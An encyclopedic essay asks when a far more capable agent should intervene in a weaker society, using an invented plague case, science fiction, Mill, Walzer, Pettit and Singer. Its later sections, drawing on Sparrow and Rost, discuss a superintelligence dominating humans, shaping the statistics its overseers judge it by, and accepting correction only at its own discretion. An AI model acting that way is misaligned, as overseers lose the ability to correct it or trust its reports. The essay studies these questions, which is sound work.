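# When should a more capable agent intervene in the affairs of a less capable one?

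## What does it mean for a more capable agent to intervene or hold back?

The ethics of intervention across a capability gap concerns whether an agent or civilisation should act on, help, or leave alone another that is far weaker. A capability gap here is a difference in knowledge and power so large that the weaker party cannot stop, and may not even notice, what the stronger one does. Political philosophers have approached the question through colonial rule and humanitarian war, anthropologists through isolated peoples, primatologists through the animals they study, and astronomers through the apparent absence of signals from other civilisations. It also comes up in writing on superintelligence, meaning an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

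An invented case illustrates most of the difficulty. For two centuries, an observer in orbit has studied a society without anyone on the ground knowing. The society has sailing ships and printed books but doesn't know that germs cause disease. When plague breaks out in a port, the observer can identify the bacterium and could end the outbreak in an afternoon. It can see from the trade routes that, without intervention, the disease will reach every large city within three years, and it expects about a third of the population to die.

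### The range of options

Besides curing the plague, the observer can ignore the society, watch it unseen, shield it from outside threats, give it information, trade with it, change the background conditions of its life, govern it, or replace it. These options run roughly from least to most intrusive. Intervention is any deliberate act that changes the weaker party's course, whether to help, use, study or harm it. It therefore includes every option from shielding onwards, as well as watching that affects the society. Each option has reversible and irreversible forms.

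| Option | A form the observer could undo | A form it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Looks elsewhere for a day while the disease is still in one street | Looks elsewhere for three years |
| Watch unseen | Films from orbit and leaves no trace | Plants a camera that a sailor finds |
| Shield from outside threats | Holds off one infected ship with headwinds until its crew recovers | Closes the harbour for a century, so that later generations have no resistance to foreign diseases |
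| Give information | Slips one physician a hint to take or leave | Publishes the germ theory of disease |
| Trade | Sells a single cargo of medicine | Sells medicine so cheaply, for so long, that local healers give up their craft |
| Change background conditions | Thins out the rats in one city for one summer | Releases a strain of rat that cannot carry plague |
| Govern | Runs the quarantine for a season and hands it back | Rules until nobody remembers how to run a city |
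| Replace | Moves the townspeople out, staffs the port itself and returns it after the outbreak | Lets them die, or kills them painlessly, and settles its own kind there |

The ordering ranks options by how much the observer interferes in the society's life, not by how much harm results. Three years of inattention can lead to more deaths than a few months of foreign rule. Some options are also harder to undo than others. An observer can stop trading, but it cannot make people forget what it has told them, and even the supposedly reversible form of replacement may be hard to undo.

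The observer may take any of these options with or without a request. A society that has never heard of the observer can hardly ask it for help, though its people may pray for deliverance and its physicians may appeal to anyone who has a remedy. It is unclear whether the observer may treat a prayer to somebody else as an invitation. To get a proper answer, it would have to introduce itself. That would be contact, which means any exchange through which the weaker party learns that the stronger one exists. Contact is about as irreversible as anything in the table, so asking permission takes away part of what the permission was supposed to protect. An observer can also intrude much more deeply without making contact, for example by secretly altering the rats.

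After contact, the less capable agent can ask for many kinds of intervention, or for none. The port might want medicine, a blockade or a period of competent government, or it might tell the observer to go away. In one episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, scientists on the verge of faster-than-light travel ask the visiting crew to leave without telling the public that they came. Replacement can also be voluntary, at least in fiction. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), some ageing artificial worlds choose to die and give up the material of their planets for new ventures.

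### Restraint, indifference and inability

Suppose the observer does nothing and the plague runs its course. This is restraint if the observer could have acted and had some reason to, but chose not to, for example because it thinks the society should find its own way to medicine. It is indifference if the observer has no concern for these people either way. The observer may also lack the means to help, because the probe carries cameras but no laboratory, or because the only compound that kills the bacterium would also kill the crops. People in the port would see the same thing in all three cases, and also if there were no observer.

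These observers would act differently if circumstances changed. One that is exercising restraint might intervene if a disease were about to kill everyone, or if someone pleaded with it directly. One that lacks the means will intervene once it has better equipment. An indifferent observer gives no reason to expect help. If it comes to want the river for its own purposes, it will take it, and the port will have survived until then only because it had nothing the observer wanted. So a society that has gone unharmed for a long time cannot conclude that anyone is being careful with it.

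Better evidence would be extra effort by the stronger party to avoid a disturbance, such as fetching ore from a distant planet when an inhabited one is closer. But the weaker party would have trouble seeing such effort, especially if the stronger one is hiding.

A more capable agent that stays silent may also be preparing to attack. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* opens with Martians studying humanity as a man with a microscope studies the creatures in a drop of water, while they plan an invasion. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes the passage beside the zoo hypothesis, the proposal that extraterrestrial civilisations know of Earth and deliberately leave it alone. While the observers only watch, the people being observed cannot tell whether they plan to invade or to leave them alone.

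### Early and fictional origins

The Russian spaceflight theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1933), in *Planets are inhabited by living creatures*, answered people who doubted that other worlds had inhabitants because none had ever visited. He replied that the time had not yet come, just as Australians and Americans had waited many thousands of years before Europeans arrived. News of other worlds might set off massacres among humans. Humans, who already kill one another and treat animals cruelly, might also take the visitors for rivals and die in a one-sided fight that the visitors do not want. On this account, higher beings are holding back. But Tsiolkovsky added that they are powerless to communicate with us, much as we cannot hold a reasonable conversation with dogs and monkeys. He did not choose between restraint and inability as the explanation for their absence.

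Two years later, Tsiolkovsky described a much harsher policy in *The Cosmic Philosophy* (1981), an essay written in May 1935 and published long after his death. In it, beings from advanced planets visit worlds with primitive animal life, destroy that life with as little suffering as possible, and settle their own perfected breed in its place. He argued that this reduces total suffering, because the animals would otherwise go on destroying one another in agony for millions of years, while replacement ends the agony in a few years or even days. He explained Earth's continued suffering by saying that perfect worlds also regress and need renewal. A few late-developing planets, including Earth, may produce better results than the old ones did, so the advanced beings leave them to their "inevitable torment". On this account, humanity is left free because others expect to benefit from its development,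 and it presumably keeps that freedom only while it looks promising.

*Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence* (Finney, Lytkin and Finney, 2000) credits Tsiolkovsky with anticipating the explanations that John Ball and others offered in the 1970s for the absence of extraterrestrial visitors.

In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the Symbiotics, a partnership between a fish-like and a spider-like species, find worlds at about the stage of modern humanity and leave them to develop on their own. They hide for fear that the natives would otherwise lose their independence of mind, and they take minerals only from uninhabited planets nearby. In certain crises, though, they secretly send a telepathic influence that helps a world meet its difficulties with more vigour, and the world then advances, seemingly naturally and with ease, to unity and utopia. They reveal themselves once it has begun to explore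 its neighbours. They don't help worlds that cannot advance, but preserve them for scientific interest, as humans preserve wild animals in national parks, and watch their civilisations rise and collapse over aeons.

Helping a people in secret raises two problems. The people helped wrongly believe that they solved their own crisis, and somebody has to decide which worlds are worth helping.

Later in the same book, an alliance of mad empires begins to annihilate the most civilised worlds in the galaxy. The Symbiotics have the power to stop it, but they wait calmly until three systems of worlds are destroyed. Then they intervene by restoring the individuals in the empires to sanity. A few young worlds recover. On most of the others, people cannot live with what they now understand, and they sink into barbarism or kill themselves. Both the waiting and the intervention do harm, and Stapledon's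 narrator finds them about equally hard to watch.

In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), by the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the more capable agent is a communist Earth and the less capable one is a planet in its Middle Ages. According to passages quoted in the complete review's *Hard to be a God*, 250 operatives live among the locals in disguise and transmit everything they see to historians on Earth, and the first to arrive were "completely forbidden to do anything". By the time of the story, they may nudge events but not use force. The hero, Anton, passes as a nobleman in the kingdom of Arkanar, where a minister has started to exterminate anyone who can read. Gerhard's *Representation of History in the Brothers Strugatsky's Novel* (2018) recounts how Anton hides doctors, teachers and poets and smuggles them into neighbouring kingdoms. After the woman he loves is killed, he slaughters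 the enemy.

For most of *Hard to Be a God*, Anton holds back because of a forecast. Earth's historians have a recognisably Marxist theory that every society passes from feudalism through capitalism to communism, and that trying to skip a stage would ruin this progress. In a review for Strange Horizons (2015), Gautam Bhatia highlights Anton's complaint that the "Problem of Nonviolent Impact", the official name for his predicament, amounts in his conditions to "scientifically justified inaction". Then something very like fascism emerges in Arkanar several centuries early, which the theory cannot explain. A rule of restraint based on a prediction is only as reliable as that prediction, and the people on the spot may be the first to see it fail.

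Intervening is no simpler than holding back. The Theopolis Institute's *Let us Fix the World* reproduces a conversation in which Anton asks the learned Budach what God should do to make the world good. Budach begins with plenty of food, clothing and shelter for everyone, and Anton asks whether that is all. Other books by the Strugatsky brothers return to the secret agents of progress, and the Russian-language article *Братья Стругацкие* concludes that the brothers thought such meddling too often does more harm than good.

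*Star Trek* made the idea famous with the Prime Directive, which most accounts credit to the producer Gene L. Coon. It entered the series in its first season, two or three years after the Strugatskys' novel. It is a non-interference rule, a standing policy of not contacting or altering less capable societies. Until a society reaches a certain level of development, usually the discovery of faster-than-light travel, Starfleet crews may not identify themselves or their mission to it, interfere with its social, cultural or technological development, or mention space or other worlds. In one episode, Captain Picard defends the rule by saying that interference with a less developed civilisation, however well meant, has invariably ended in disaster.

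The writers then spent decades testing the rule. In one story, we learn that Starfleet has let sixty races die out when it could have stepped in. In another, set before the Directive exists, a ship's doctor agonises over whether to give a cure to a species with a deadly disease, much as in the plague case. Other stories are about what the rule requires once somebody has broken it. When a rival empire arms one side in a planet's war, Captain Kirk arms the other side to restore the balance and starts an arms race. In another story, benefactors have kept a desert people alive without contact by hiding weather machines inside artificial mountains. The machines are now breaking down, and a religion has grown up around them. Without repairs the people will die, so leaving now would affect them as much as arriving did. Captains break the Directive often and rarely suffer for it, so in practice the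 captain largely decides how much the rule constrains the crew.

### Reasoning from ecosystems and from human societies

Nobody has watched two civilisations meet across a gap of this size, so writers reason from the nearest cases on record, which are human dealings with ecosystems and powerful human societies' dealings with weaker ones. Tsiolkovsky used both, citing Australians and Americans as well as wolves, snakes and gorillas. It makes sense to use both. The gap in capability between humans and other animals is roughly the right size, and people have long culled, fenced, fed and vaccinated creatures that did not understand what was happening. Human history adds political examples, from treaties and occupations to the no-contact policies that some governments keep towards isolated peoples.

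The main weakness of the ecological comparison is that animals cannot express a political will. A biologist can see whether a herd is starving or thriving, but the herd cannot ask for independence or refuse treatment for a disease. Success in wildlife management usually means healthy populations. Anyone who applies that standard to the port will find little wrong with governing its people, or even replacing them, as long as the overall results are good. Tsiolkovsky argues for painless replacement in this way, weighing suffering and happiness without considering whether the creatures to be replaced would object.

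Human societies can object, but they differ far less in ability than the agents in the imagined cases do. People on the two sides of a colonial frontier had the same kind of mind. Those with the weaker weapons could learn the newcomers' language, guess at their motives, bargain with them and copy their guns. The two sides differed in tools, organisation and exposure to disease, whereas the agents in the imagined cases differ in understanding, and the weaker one might fail to grasp an offer even after a patient explanation. Historical cases may therefore lead us to overestimate how far such an agent could consent or resist. Picard's claim about disaster has the same weakness because it generalises from human history.

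In both comparisons, humans are also the strong party. Nielsen warns against projecting human motives onto extraterrestrial observers, who may have some motives that humans lack, and suggests that for now we can at most list the possibilities and try to weigh them. Human ideas of time may not carry over either. Nielsen calculates that the ten thousand years of human civilisation would be one per cent of the life of a million-year-old civilisation, so three years of plague might seem a very short time to wait to an observer of that age.

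## Does a less capable society have a right to be left alone?

Modern arguments about whether a strong country should leave a weaker one alone often start from John Stuart Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), which asks when one country may interfere in another's internal affairs. Mill had recently retired from the East India Company, which had governed much of India. The essay begins by praising British foreign policy as unselfish and noting that foreigners refuse to believe it (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*). Mill partly blamed British ministers, who kept telling Parliament that they had stayed out of foreign affairs because no English interest was involved. He believed they meant only to claim a right of self-defence, but foreigners would take them at their word and conclude that Britain was happy to interfere whenever it gained by it. A country that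 really had this policy would leave its neighbours alone out of indifference rather than restraint.

### Why Mill thought a people must win its own freedom

The hardest case for Mill is whether a free country may help a people fighting its own rulers for free institutions. He generally says no, because outsiders can seldom be confident that their help would do these people any good, even if it won the war. He thinks the only test worth much of whether a people is ready for free government is whether enough of them to prevail will work and risk their lives for it. If they won't, an outside army can remove the tyrant but can't make them more determined. Sooner or later the new government, or a general with troops behind him, will try to take the new liberties away, and too few people will defend them. The new rulers may even keep the parliament and the elections as empty forms.

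Mill thinks people acquire the habits of free citizens by fighting for their own freedom. One objection is that nobody can learn those habits under a despot, so a people must be freed before it can become fit for freedom. Mill grants that this would settle the matter if intervention really made people free. But in his view, people become attached to what they have fought for and learn during the struggle to put their country's interest above their own, so an outsider who wins the war for them deprives them of that education.

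This is a prediction about what happens after an intervention, and Mill offers little evidence for it beyond a remark that even countries which freed themselves have lost their freedom again. But occupying armies helped set up lasting democracies in West Germany and Japan after 1945, though both countries had held elections before. *A Few Words on Mill Walzer and Nonintervention* (2009), published by the Carnegie Council, stresses how much Mill's reasoning depends on consequences and calls for better criteria for judging when an intervention will do more good than harm. Mill himself wrote that helping could "seldom" be right, though he would not go so far as to say never.

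The prediction also applies only to things that people have to keep defending. Medicine, for example, works just as well on a patient who did nothing to earn it. In the case of the plague-stricken port, Mill's argument would count against overthrowing the king but hardly against providing the cure.

Mill allows several exceptions. A free country threatened by a coalition of despots may treat the popular party in each of their countries as an ally. If it wins a defensive war against a despot, it may refuse to make peace until someone else is in charge. Neighbouring powers may also step into a civil war and demand a compromise if the sides are too evenly matched for the war to end soon, or if one side could win only by savage repression. Mill says that European governments had already done this several times, for example between Greece and Turkey.

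Mill made a further exception for people held down by foreigners, or by a native tyrant with foreign troops. Such a people may love freedom and be able to keep it, yet lose to a much larger army, so their defeat is not evidence that they were unfit for freedom. In 1849 the Hungarians looked likely to win their war of independence against Austria until Russia intervened and crushed them. Mill thought England should have announced that it would help Hungary if Russia helped Austria. He argued that if free countries follow a rule of non-intervention that despots ignore, the rule only stops help from reaching the right side. He therefore called intervention to enforce non-intervention "always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent".

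This exception matters a good deal when one party is far more capable than the others. A society cannot show that it can govern itself if a much stronger power decides the outcome. So Mill's argument for leaving a people to its own struggles is also an argument for shielding it from other outsiders.

### The peoples Mill excluded

Mill meant the rule against intervention to protect only what he called civilised nations, and he gave two main reasons for denying it to "barbarians". The first was that international morality depends on reciprocity, and barbarians would not reciprocate because their minds were not capable of so great an effort. The second was that conquest by foreigners was likely to benefit them, while independence generally held them back. As evidence, he asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off outside the Roman Empire. He thought such peoples had no rights as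 nations except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations as soon as possible, but that the ordinary moral rules between individuals still applied to them.

Mill used this exception to defend colonial rule, including in Oude (now usually spelled Awadh), a kingdom in northern India. Britain had broken the military power of the Indian states to secure its own possessions, then lent their princes troops to replace the armies they had lost. Without the fear of invasion or revolt to restrain them, many princes governed atrociously or hardly at all. Mill held Britain responsible because its protection had kept them in power. A treaty obliged Oude's ruler to reform, but Britain protested and threatened for fifty years without acting. Britain annexed the kingdom in 1856, which Mill called the "criminally tardy discharge of an imperative duty".

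Mill was right that a power which has kept a tyrant on his throne cannot plead non-interference when his subjects suffer. But each British intervention created the grounds for the next, and at every stage the same government diagnosed the problem and chose the remedy. It eventually collected the taxes too. Classifying Indians as barbarous removed the one principle that might have stopped these interventions. The classification was also doubtful on Mill's own terms, since British officials had been signing treaties with Indian rulers for decades and must have expected them to keep some promises. In 1857, a year after the annexation, Oude became a centre of the great rebellion against British rule, and many of its people were evidently willing to face danger to end that rule. They lost, but by Mill's reasoning about Hungary, losing to a stronger foreign army does not show whether a people is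 fit to govern itself.

Most of Mill's argument holds without the exception. He claims that a people has to win its freedom from its own rulers, and this doesn't depend on how advanced either of them is. But once the rule covers everyone, a colonial government counts as a foreign yoke that other countries may help the colonised to throw off, so the empire Mill defended is wrong under his own theory.

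*Decolonization and Self-Determination* argues that colonial rule had to end because subject peoples could not affirm the institutions their rulers imposed on them. On this view, they had a claim to be partners in a political system they could reasonably accept as their own. A well-run colony with low taxes and good hospitals could still violate that claim. The paper rejects as one-sided both an instrumentalist account of what was wrong with colonial rule and a democratic one, which locates the wrong in the lack of elected representatives.

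### Walzer's presumption in favour of existing states

The American political theorist Michael Walzer revived Mill's argument, without its exception for barbarians, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He answered his critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), arguing that foreigners must presume a certain "fit" between a people and its government. They must treat the state as a community governed according to its own traditions, even if it is oppressive by democratic standards. They must also presume that its citizens would resist an invasion.

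Walzer argues that a government can be illegitimate at home and still have a right not to be invaded. Its citizens may judge that it doesn't represent them and rebel, or they may put up with it because they are loyal, are used to it, or think a revolt would fail. A foreign army that overthrows the tyrant takes that decision away from them. One objection is that people living under a tyrant have no rights left for an invader to violate. Walzer replies that they still have the right to make their own revolution or not to make one.

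He gives two reasons for the presumption. Foreigners know too little about a country's history and loyalties to judge whether its people accept their government. People also have an interest in living under institutions they have worked out among themselves, even if the process is slow and brutal. His example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels failed to overthrow the Somoza government in September 1978 and succeeded the following summer. In between, they built a wider alliance, for which they had to make fairly explicit commitments about the kind of regime they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, that bargaining would have stopped, and the rescuers and their favourite faction would have chosen the new regime.

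Walzer accepts that the presumption sometimes fails. Outsiders may help a nation that is in active revolt against an empire or a multinational state, and they may enter a civil war to counter another foreign power that has already joined it. They may also act against a government that massacres or enslaves its people, and in 1980 he added governments that expel very large numbers of people. In these last cases, he thinks that either the government does not fit the community or no community is left. Nardin points out in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* that the victims of a massacre do not have to prove themselves by fighting back first. Walzer does not think ordinary tyranny justifies intervention.

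Walzer's most useful case for thinking about large differences in power is an intervention without an army. He imagines an Algeria ruled by a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's history. Sweden has a chemical that would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat if it were added to the water supply. They would lose their old political and religious culture but wouldn't miss it, and they would gain the knowledge, ability and will to build a state that respected their rights and treated women as equals. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better than what the Algerians have, but he is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.

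Mill's prediction doesn't hold for the chemical. He thought that outsiders could bestow institutions but not the determination to keep them, and the chemical supplies both. Resistance isn't a problem either, since nobody notices anything to resist and everybody is content afterwards. Nor can Walzer appeal to the Swedes' poor judgement, because he stipulates that the new regime is better. He is left with the claim that Algerian religion and politics are valuable to Algerians, and that a foreigner's valuation cannot override this. Readers who think that only the welfare of individuals matters will find this hard to accept, especially where Algerian women are concerned. But the case separates objections to the usual methods of intervention from an objection to intervention itself.

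### Whether rulers speak for the ruled

Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban accused Walzer of putting the rights of states above the rights of individuals. They thought his theory protected tyrants because it treated a country like a person with a will of its own. An adult who refuses medical treatment bears the consequences personally, but when government officials refuse help for a country, other people may die as a result.

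In *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban called the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. He argued that protecting basic rights to security and subsistence can justify breaching a state's sovereignty. Doppelt asked why anyone should call the result of a civil war self-determination if it reflects only which side had more guns. Wasserstrom thought a modern state could realistically control its citizens without their genuine consent.

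Walzer answered that soldiers and policemen come from families, villages and classes, and will not fight long for a regime without social support. This is true of most armies, but it shows only that part of the society supports the regime, which may be oppressing the rest. Mill had made the same point in 1862, during the American Civil War, when English writers said that the South had a right to secede if it wished to. He asked whether anyone had consulted the four million slaves.

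Walzer also argued that without separate political communities people would have nowhere to enforce their rights, and that a brutal world government would leave no place of refuge. These are good arguments against merging all states into one, but weaker arguments for denying outside help to the victims of a particular government.

However, the critics don't show that outsiders would do better. McMahan, in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, observes that most interventions serve the intervening state, and that even a state with a good cause is almost certain to exploit its advantage in harmful ways. McMahan still rejects a nearly absolute rule against intervention. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of the article, recognising that there are different ideals of self-determination leads to a more permissive doctrine. Self-determination here means a community's control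 of its own affairs, including the freedom to make its own mistakes. If a ruling minority makes the mistakes and everyone else suffers for them, a non-interference rule protects the minority's freedom better than the community's.

The observer above the port therefore cannot find out what "the society" wants by asking the king. If he turned down the cure to avoid looking weak, he would be deciding for several million people who might want it badly.

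### Whether the argument needs equals

Mill and Walzer were writing about human societies. Some of the reasons for restraint lose their force when one party is vastly more capable, while others become stronger.

| Reason for leaving a society alone | What happens to it when the capability gap is very large |
|---|---|
| Each side keeps the rule because the other does | It fails, since the weaker side has little to offer or withhold |
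| Outsiders understand the society too poorly to judge it | It weakens, since a patient observer may know the society better than its members do |
| The people would resist | It weakens, since they may be unable to resist or even to notice |
| Freedom lasts only if people win it themselves | It holds, unless the stronger party can also change their character |
| Interveners exploit their advantage | It becomes stronger, since nobody can stop them |
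| People have a stake in institutions that they made themselves | It is unaffected |

The argument for a right to be left alone doesn't require equal capability, but when capabilities are unequal it depends mainly on two claims: that people have a stake in their own institutions, and that nobody can safely be trusted with so much power over them. Some writers on animal ethics grant a form of sovereignty even to wild animals.

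Mill's exception for barbarians compares weaker peoples to children, a comparison worth testing separately. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good, and Mill was among its best-known opponents. In *On Liberty*, also published in 1859, he allowed society only to advise, instruct or persuade an adult for the adult's own good, or to keep its distance. He reserved this protection for people "of full age, and the ordinary amount of understanding", which excluded children. He also excluded societies he considered backward, likening them to people under age.

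A large capability gap does not by itself put the weaker party in a child's position. Adults control their own lives because they understand their choices well enough, however they compare with the cleverest person available. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it, and does not become less competent when a better surgeon joins the hospital. Likewise, the people of the port know how to run it whether or not an observer is overhead.

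Members of a less capable society may still be unable to make some decisions competently. If a more capable agent offered them a treaty with obligations lasting ten thousand years, or a drug that rewrote their memories, they might understand the offer about as well as a six-year-old understands a mortgage. They might need something like a guardian for those decisions, but that would not mean they needed one for their taxes or marriages. A guardian with strong views about taxes and marriages could easily overlook this difference and interfere in them too.

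Guardianship of children also comes with conditions that are absent when the gap in capability is permanent. Children grow up, and a good guardian prepares them to manage without one. Courts and relatives can remove a bad guardian. The guardian was once a child too and has some idea of what it is like. A society that will never catch up with its guardian never comes of age, and no court has authority over both. Mill said that rulers should prepare a conquered people for nationhood as soon as possible, but he left those rulers to decide when the people were ready.

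Opponents of paternalism can accept some interventions, however. Mill argues in *On Liberty* that a passer-by may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The people of the port presumably do not want to die of plague, and they have never chosen to go without a cure they haven't heard of, so killing the bacterium would not override any decision of theirs. It would be different if they had learned about the cure and refused it, or if the observer used the epidemic to reform their religion. The harder problem of inferring what weaker beings want arises when they could not understand the options even after an explanation.

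### Freedom as the absence of a master

So far the question has been which acts by the stronger party wrong the weaker one. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a republican tradition in political thought, argues that merely having the power to act wrongs the weaker party, even if the stronger one never uses it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) explains Pettit's theory and applies it to superintelligence.

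According to Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to take account of the affected people's interests as those people judge them. A government interferes with citizens by taxing them, but it does not dominate them if they can effectively contest the tax and the government has to answer. A slaveholder who is fond of his slaves and never gives them an order does not interfere with them, but he still dominates them because he could start tomorrow. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without having to flatter anyone or guess at anyone's mood.

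Many people instead think of freedom as not being stopped from doing what one wants. The port has been free in that sense throughout the two centuries in which the observer has watched and done nothing, but it has not been free in Pettit's sense, although nobody there has noticed.

Sparrow starts from a remark by the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that once computers were in control, they might decide to keep us as pets if we were lucky. Much writing on AI risk asks how to ensure that a superintelligence would be kind to us. Sparrow replies that even under a kind one, we would still be in the position of pets. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as its owner allows it. People living under a kind superintelligence would likewise survive only for as long as it chose to let them, and they would have good reason to keep it happy.

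One objection to Pettit's account is that it implies domination is almost everywhere, because enough of your neighbours could band together and do what they liked with you. But a human coalition would have to organise, evade the law and live with the consequences, while a sufficiently capable agent would face none of these obstacles.

Another reply is that domination may be worth accepting. Sparrow does not rule out circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets, but insists that this prospect is a threat and that only spectacular benefits could justify it. If the plague is about to kill a third of the population, many people would accept a master to get the cure, and it would be odd to tell them they were wrong. Domination is a serious harm, but it is not obviously worse than every alternative.

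### Promises and outside checks

The stronger agent could perhaps give up its arbitrary power but keep its abilities by asking people what they want and carrying out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow replies that governments have to listen to citizens because citizens can ultimately overthrow them, whereas a superintelligence could listen and then do as it liked.

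A superintelligence might bind itself, or its makers might build it, so that it never wants to act against human interests. Sparrow distinguishes an agent that will not harm us from one that cannot. As long as the machine could act on a desire to harm us, we depend on what it wants. Only a design that made such a desire impossible would remove that dependence. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something so constrained would still be an agent. A fixed motive could also make a mistake permanent, because the machine's idea of our interests might drift away from our own with no way to correct it.

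If an agent cannot interfere against our interests, it does not dominate us by Pettit's definition, whether or not we would call it an agent. So a binding commitment could end domination in principle. But it is unclear how the weaker party could know that the commitment was binding, since the people who most need the guarantee are the least able to inspect it.

Human institutions usually solve this problem with outside checks. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether such checks would work on a superintelligence that held limited powers under a constitution. People could suspend or dissolve its role and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes it is at least trying to do its job, and tests the arrangement on legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience to failure.

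Rost's central claim is that the usual checks require "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in mental ability between those who govern and those they govern. Few voters follow monetary policy, for example, but legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target. Even if the central bank explains itself badly, they can question its governor and appoint a different one. With a superintelligence, these safeguards would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the superintelligence's performance for themselves. It might also be able to shape the statistics they used to judge it.

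Powerful people have sometimes given up power they might have kept. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days, and resigned at once. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he did not. Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would likewise accept correction because it concluded on its own that it should. Its overseers would then depend on it continuing to reach that conclusion.

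Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of the six tests in ways that better technology alone would not fix. Better institutions might limit the agent's scope and prevent everything from depending on a single system. Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it means to contest the decisions of an agent that far outperforms everyone contesting them.

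Rost concludes that a superintelligent governor would fail the standards for legitimacy, but this follows largely from defining it as something nobody can understand and then applying standards that require understanding. Rost replies that the standards are not rigged, because they give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. That shows they are reasonable for human institutions, but it doesn't answer the objection about the definition. Rost concedes that if a superintelligence's reasoning turned out to be merely hidden, rather than beyond human understanding, better tools for inspecting it could solve the problem of legitimacy.

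Some checks may also need less understanding than Rost's argument suggests. People can refuse to renew a mandate without following the reasoning behind a decision, as patients do when they leave a doctor they distrust. But the refusal has to take effect, so people may lack power more than understanding. Rost makes much the same point about overrides, which are worth little on paper if nobody has the practical power to use them.

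That power could come from other strong agents. Rost analyses a single superintelligence and suggests that several, with different goals, might check one another. The weaker party would then be in roughly Hungary's position in 1849, when its freedom depended on whether one great power would deter another. It would be safer than under a single master but would not control the balance that protected it. The strong agents might also reach an agreement with each other.

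If the wrong is domination, the observer above the port cannot correct it by choosing not to interfere. Even if it kept a non-interference rule for a thousand years, the people below would still be running their own affairs by its permission. Leaving would help only if it could not return. To reduce its domination, it would have to give them power over it, such as a way to detect the probe and switch it off, or to refuse its help and enforce the refusal. Doing so would require contact and would probably change their society far more than a cure for plague would. Walzer's respect for a people's own institutions and Pettit's objection to masters can therefore recommend opposite policies. Sparrow advises avoiding the situation by halting research that might lead to superintelligence, but a superior agent that already exists can't follow that advice. Its promise of restraint may make interference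 less likely, but the weaker party remains dominated as long as the agent can withdraw the promise at will.

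## When does the duty to prevent disaster outweigh restraint?

### The drowning child

About a third of the people below will die of plague unless the observer acts, and many philosophers would say that the duty to prevent those deaths outweighs any respect for their independence. The usual starting point is an example that *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) made famous. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though you will muddy your clothes.

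The example illustrates the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer also gives a weaker version, which requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. He thought the weaker version was enough for the emergency he was writing about. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, while its share of the cost of developing the supersonic airliner Concorde had passed £275 million.

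Singer argues that neither distance nor the number of other possible rescuers reduces the duty. He thought fast communication and trained relief workers had largely removed the old excuse that people far away couldn't know what help was needed. An observer that has studied a society for two centuries can't use that excuse at all. Singer also considers why most people treat famine relief as charity, which is good to give but not wrong to withhold. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had suggested that moral codes forbid whatever would make life together intolerable, and a society can get by without helping outsiders. Singer accepts that this may explain the attitude but not that it justifies it. On his view, the observer can't justify letting the port's people die on the grounds that it doesn't need the port.

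The argument extends less clearly from a child to a whole society. The child wants to get out of the pond, and the rescue hurts nobody. In a society, some people may be harming others, and a rescuer may have to fight them. The pond is a good model for the relief money Singer asked for during the Bengal emergency, which would have fed the refugees without taking anything from them. It is a poor model for the war that began in December 1971, a few weeks after he wrote, when India fought Pakistan and defeated its army in the east. East Bengal became independent Bangladesh, and most of the refugees went home. The war probably saved many lives, but it also killed thousands of soldiers and changed who ruled some seventy million people.

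The two versions of Singer's principle also differ on self-determination, which is presumably morally significant. The weaker version therefore doesn't require an intervention that takes much of it away. The stronger version does, unless the loss is comparable in moral importance to the deaths prevented. Secretly killing a bacterium takes so little control from the port that either version would probably require it, but only the stronger one could require the observer to govern the port for a generation.

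In either version, rescuers owe the duty to people, not to societies. If a kingdom breaks up peacefully, or a religion loses its last believers to old age, no one needs rescuing. An observer that steps in to save a dynasty or a language needs some other argument.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Singer's principle never requires an act that is wrong in itself, and many people think killing is wrong in a way that failing to save is not. The English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a rescue party driving to save five people from a rising tide. The party may drive past one other person who needs help, because it can't save everyone. It must not run over someone who is trapped on the road, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

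The philosopher James Rachels argued that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In his example, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man sneaks in with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and goes under, and the man watches him drown. Few people think better of the man who watched. But he could have saved the child with one hand and at no risk, so the example may show only that letting someone die is about as bad as killing when rescue is this easy and safe.

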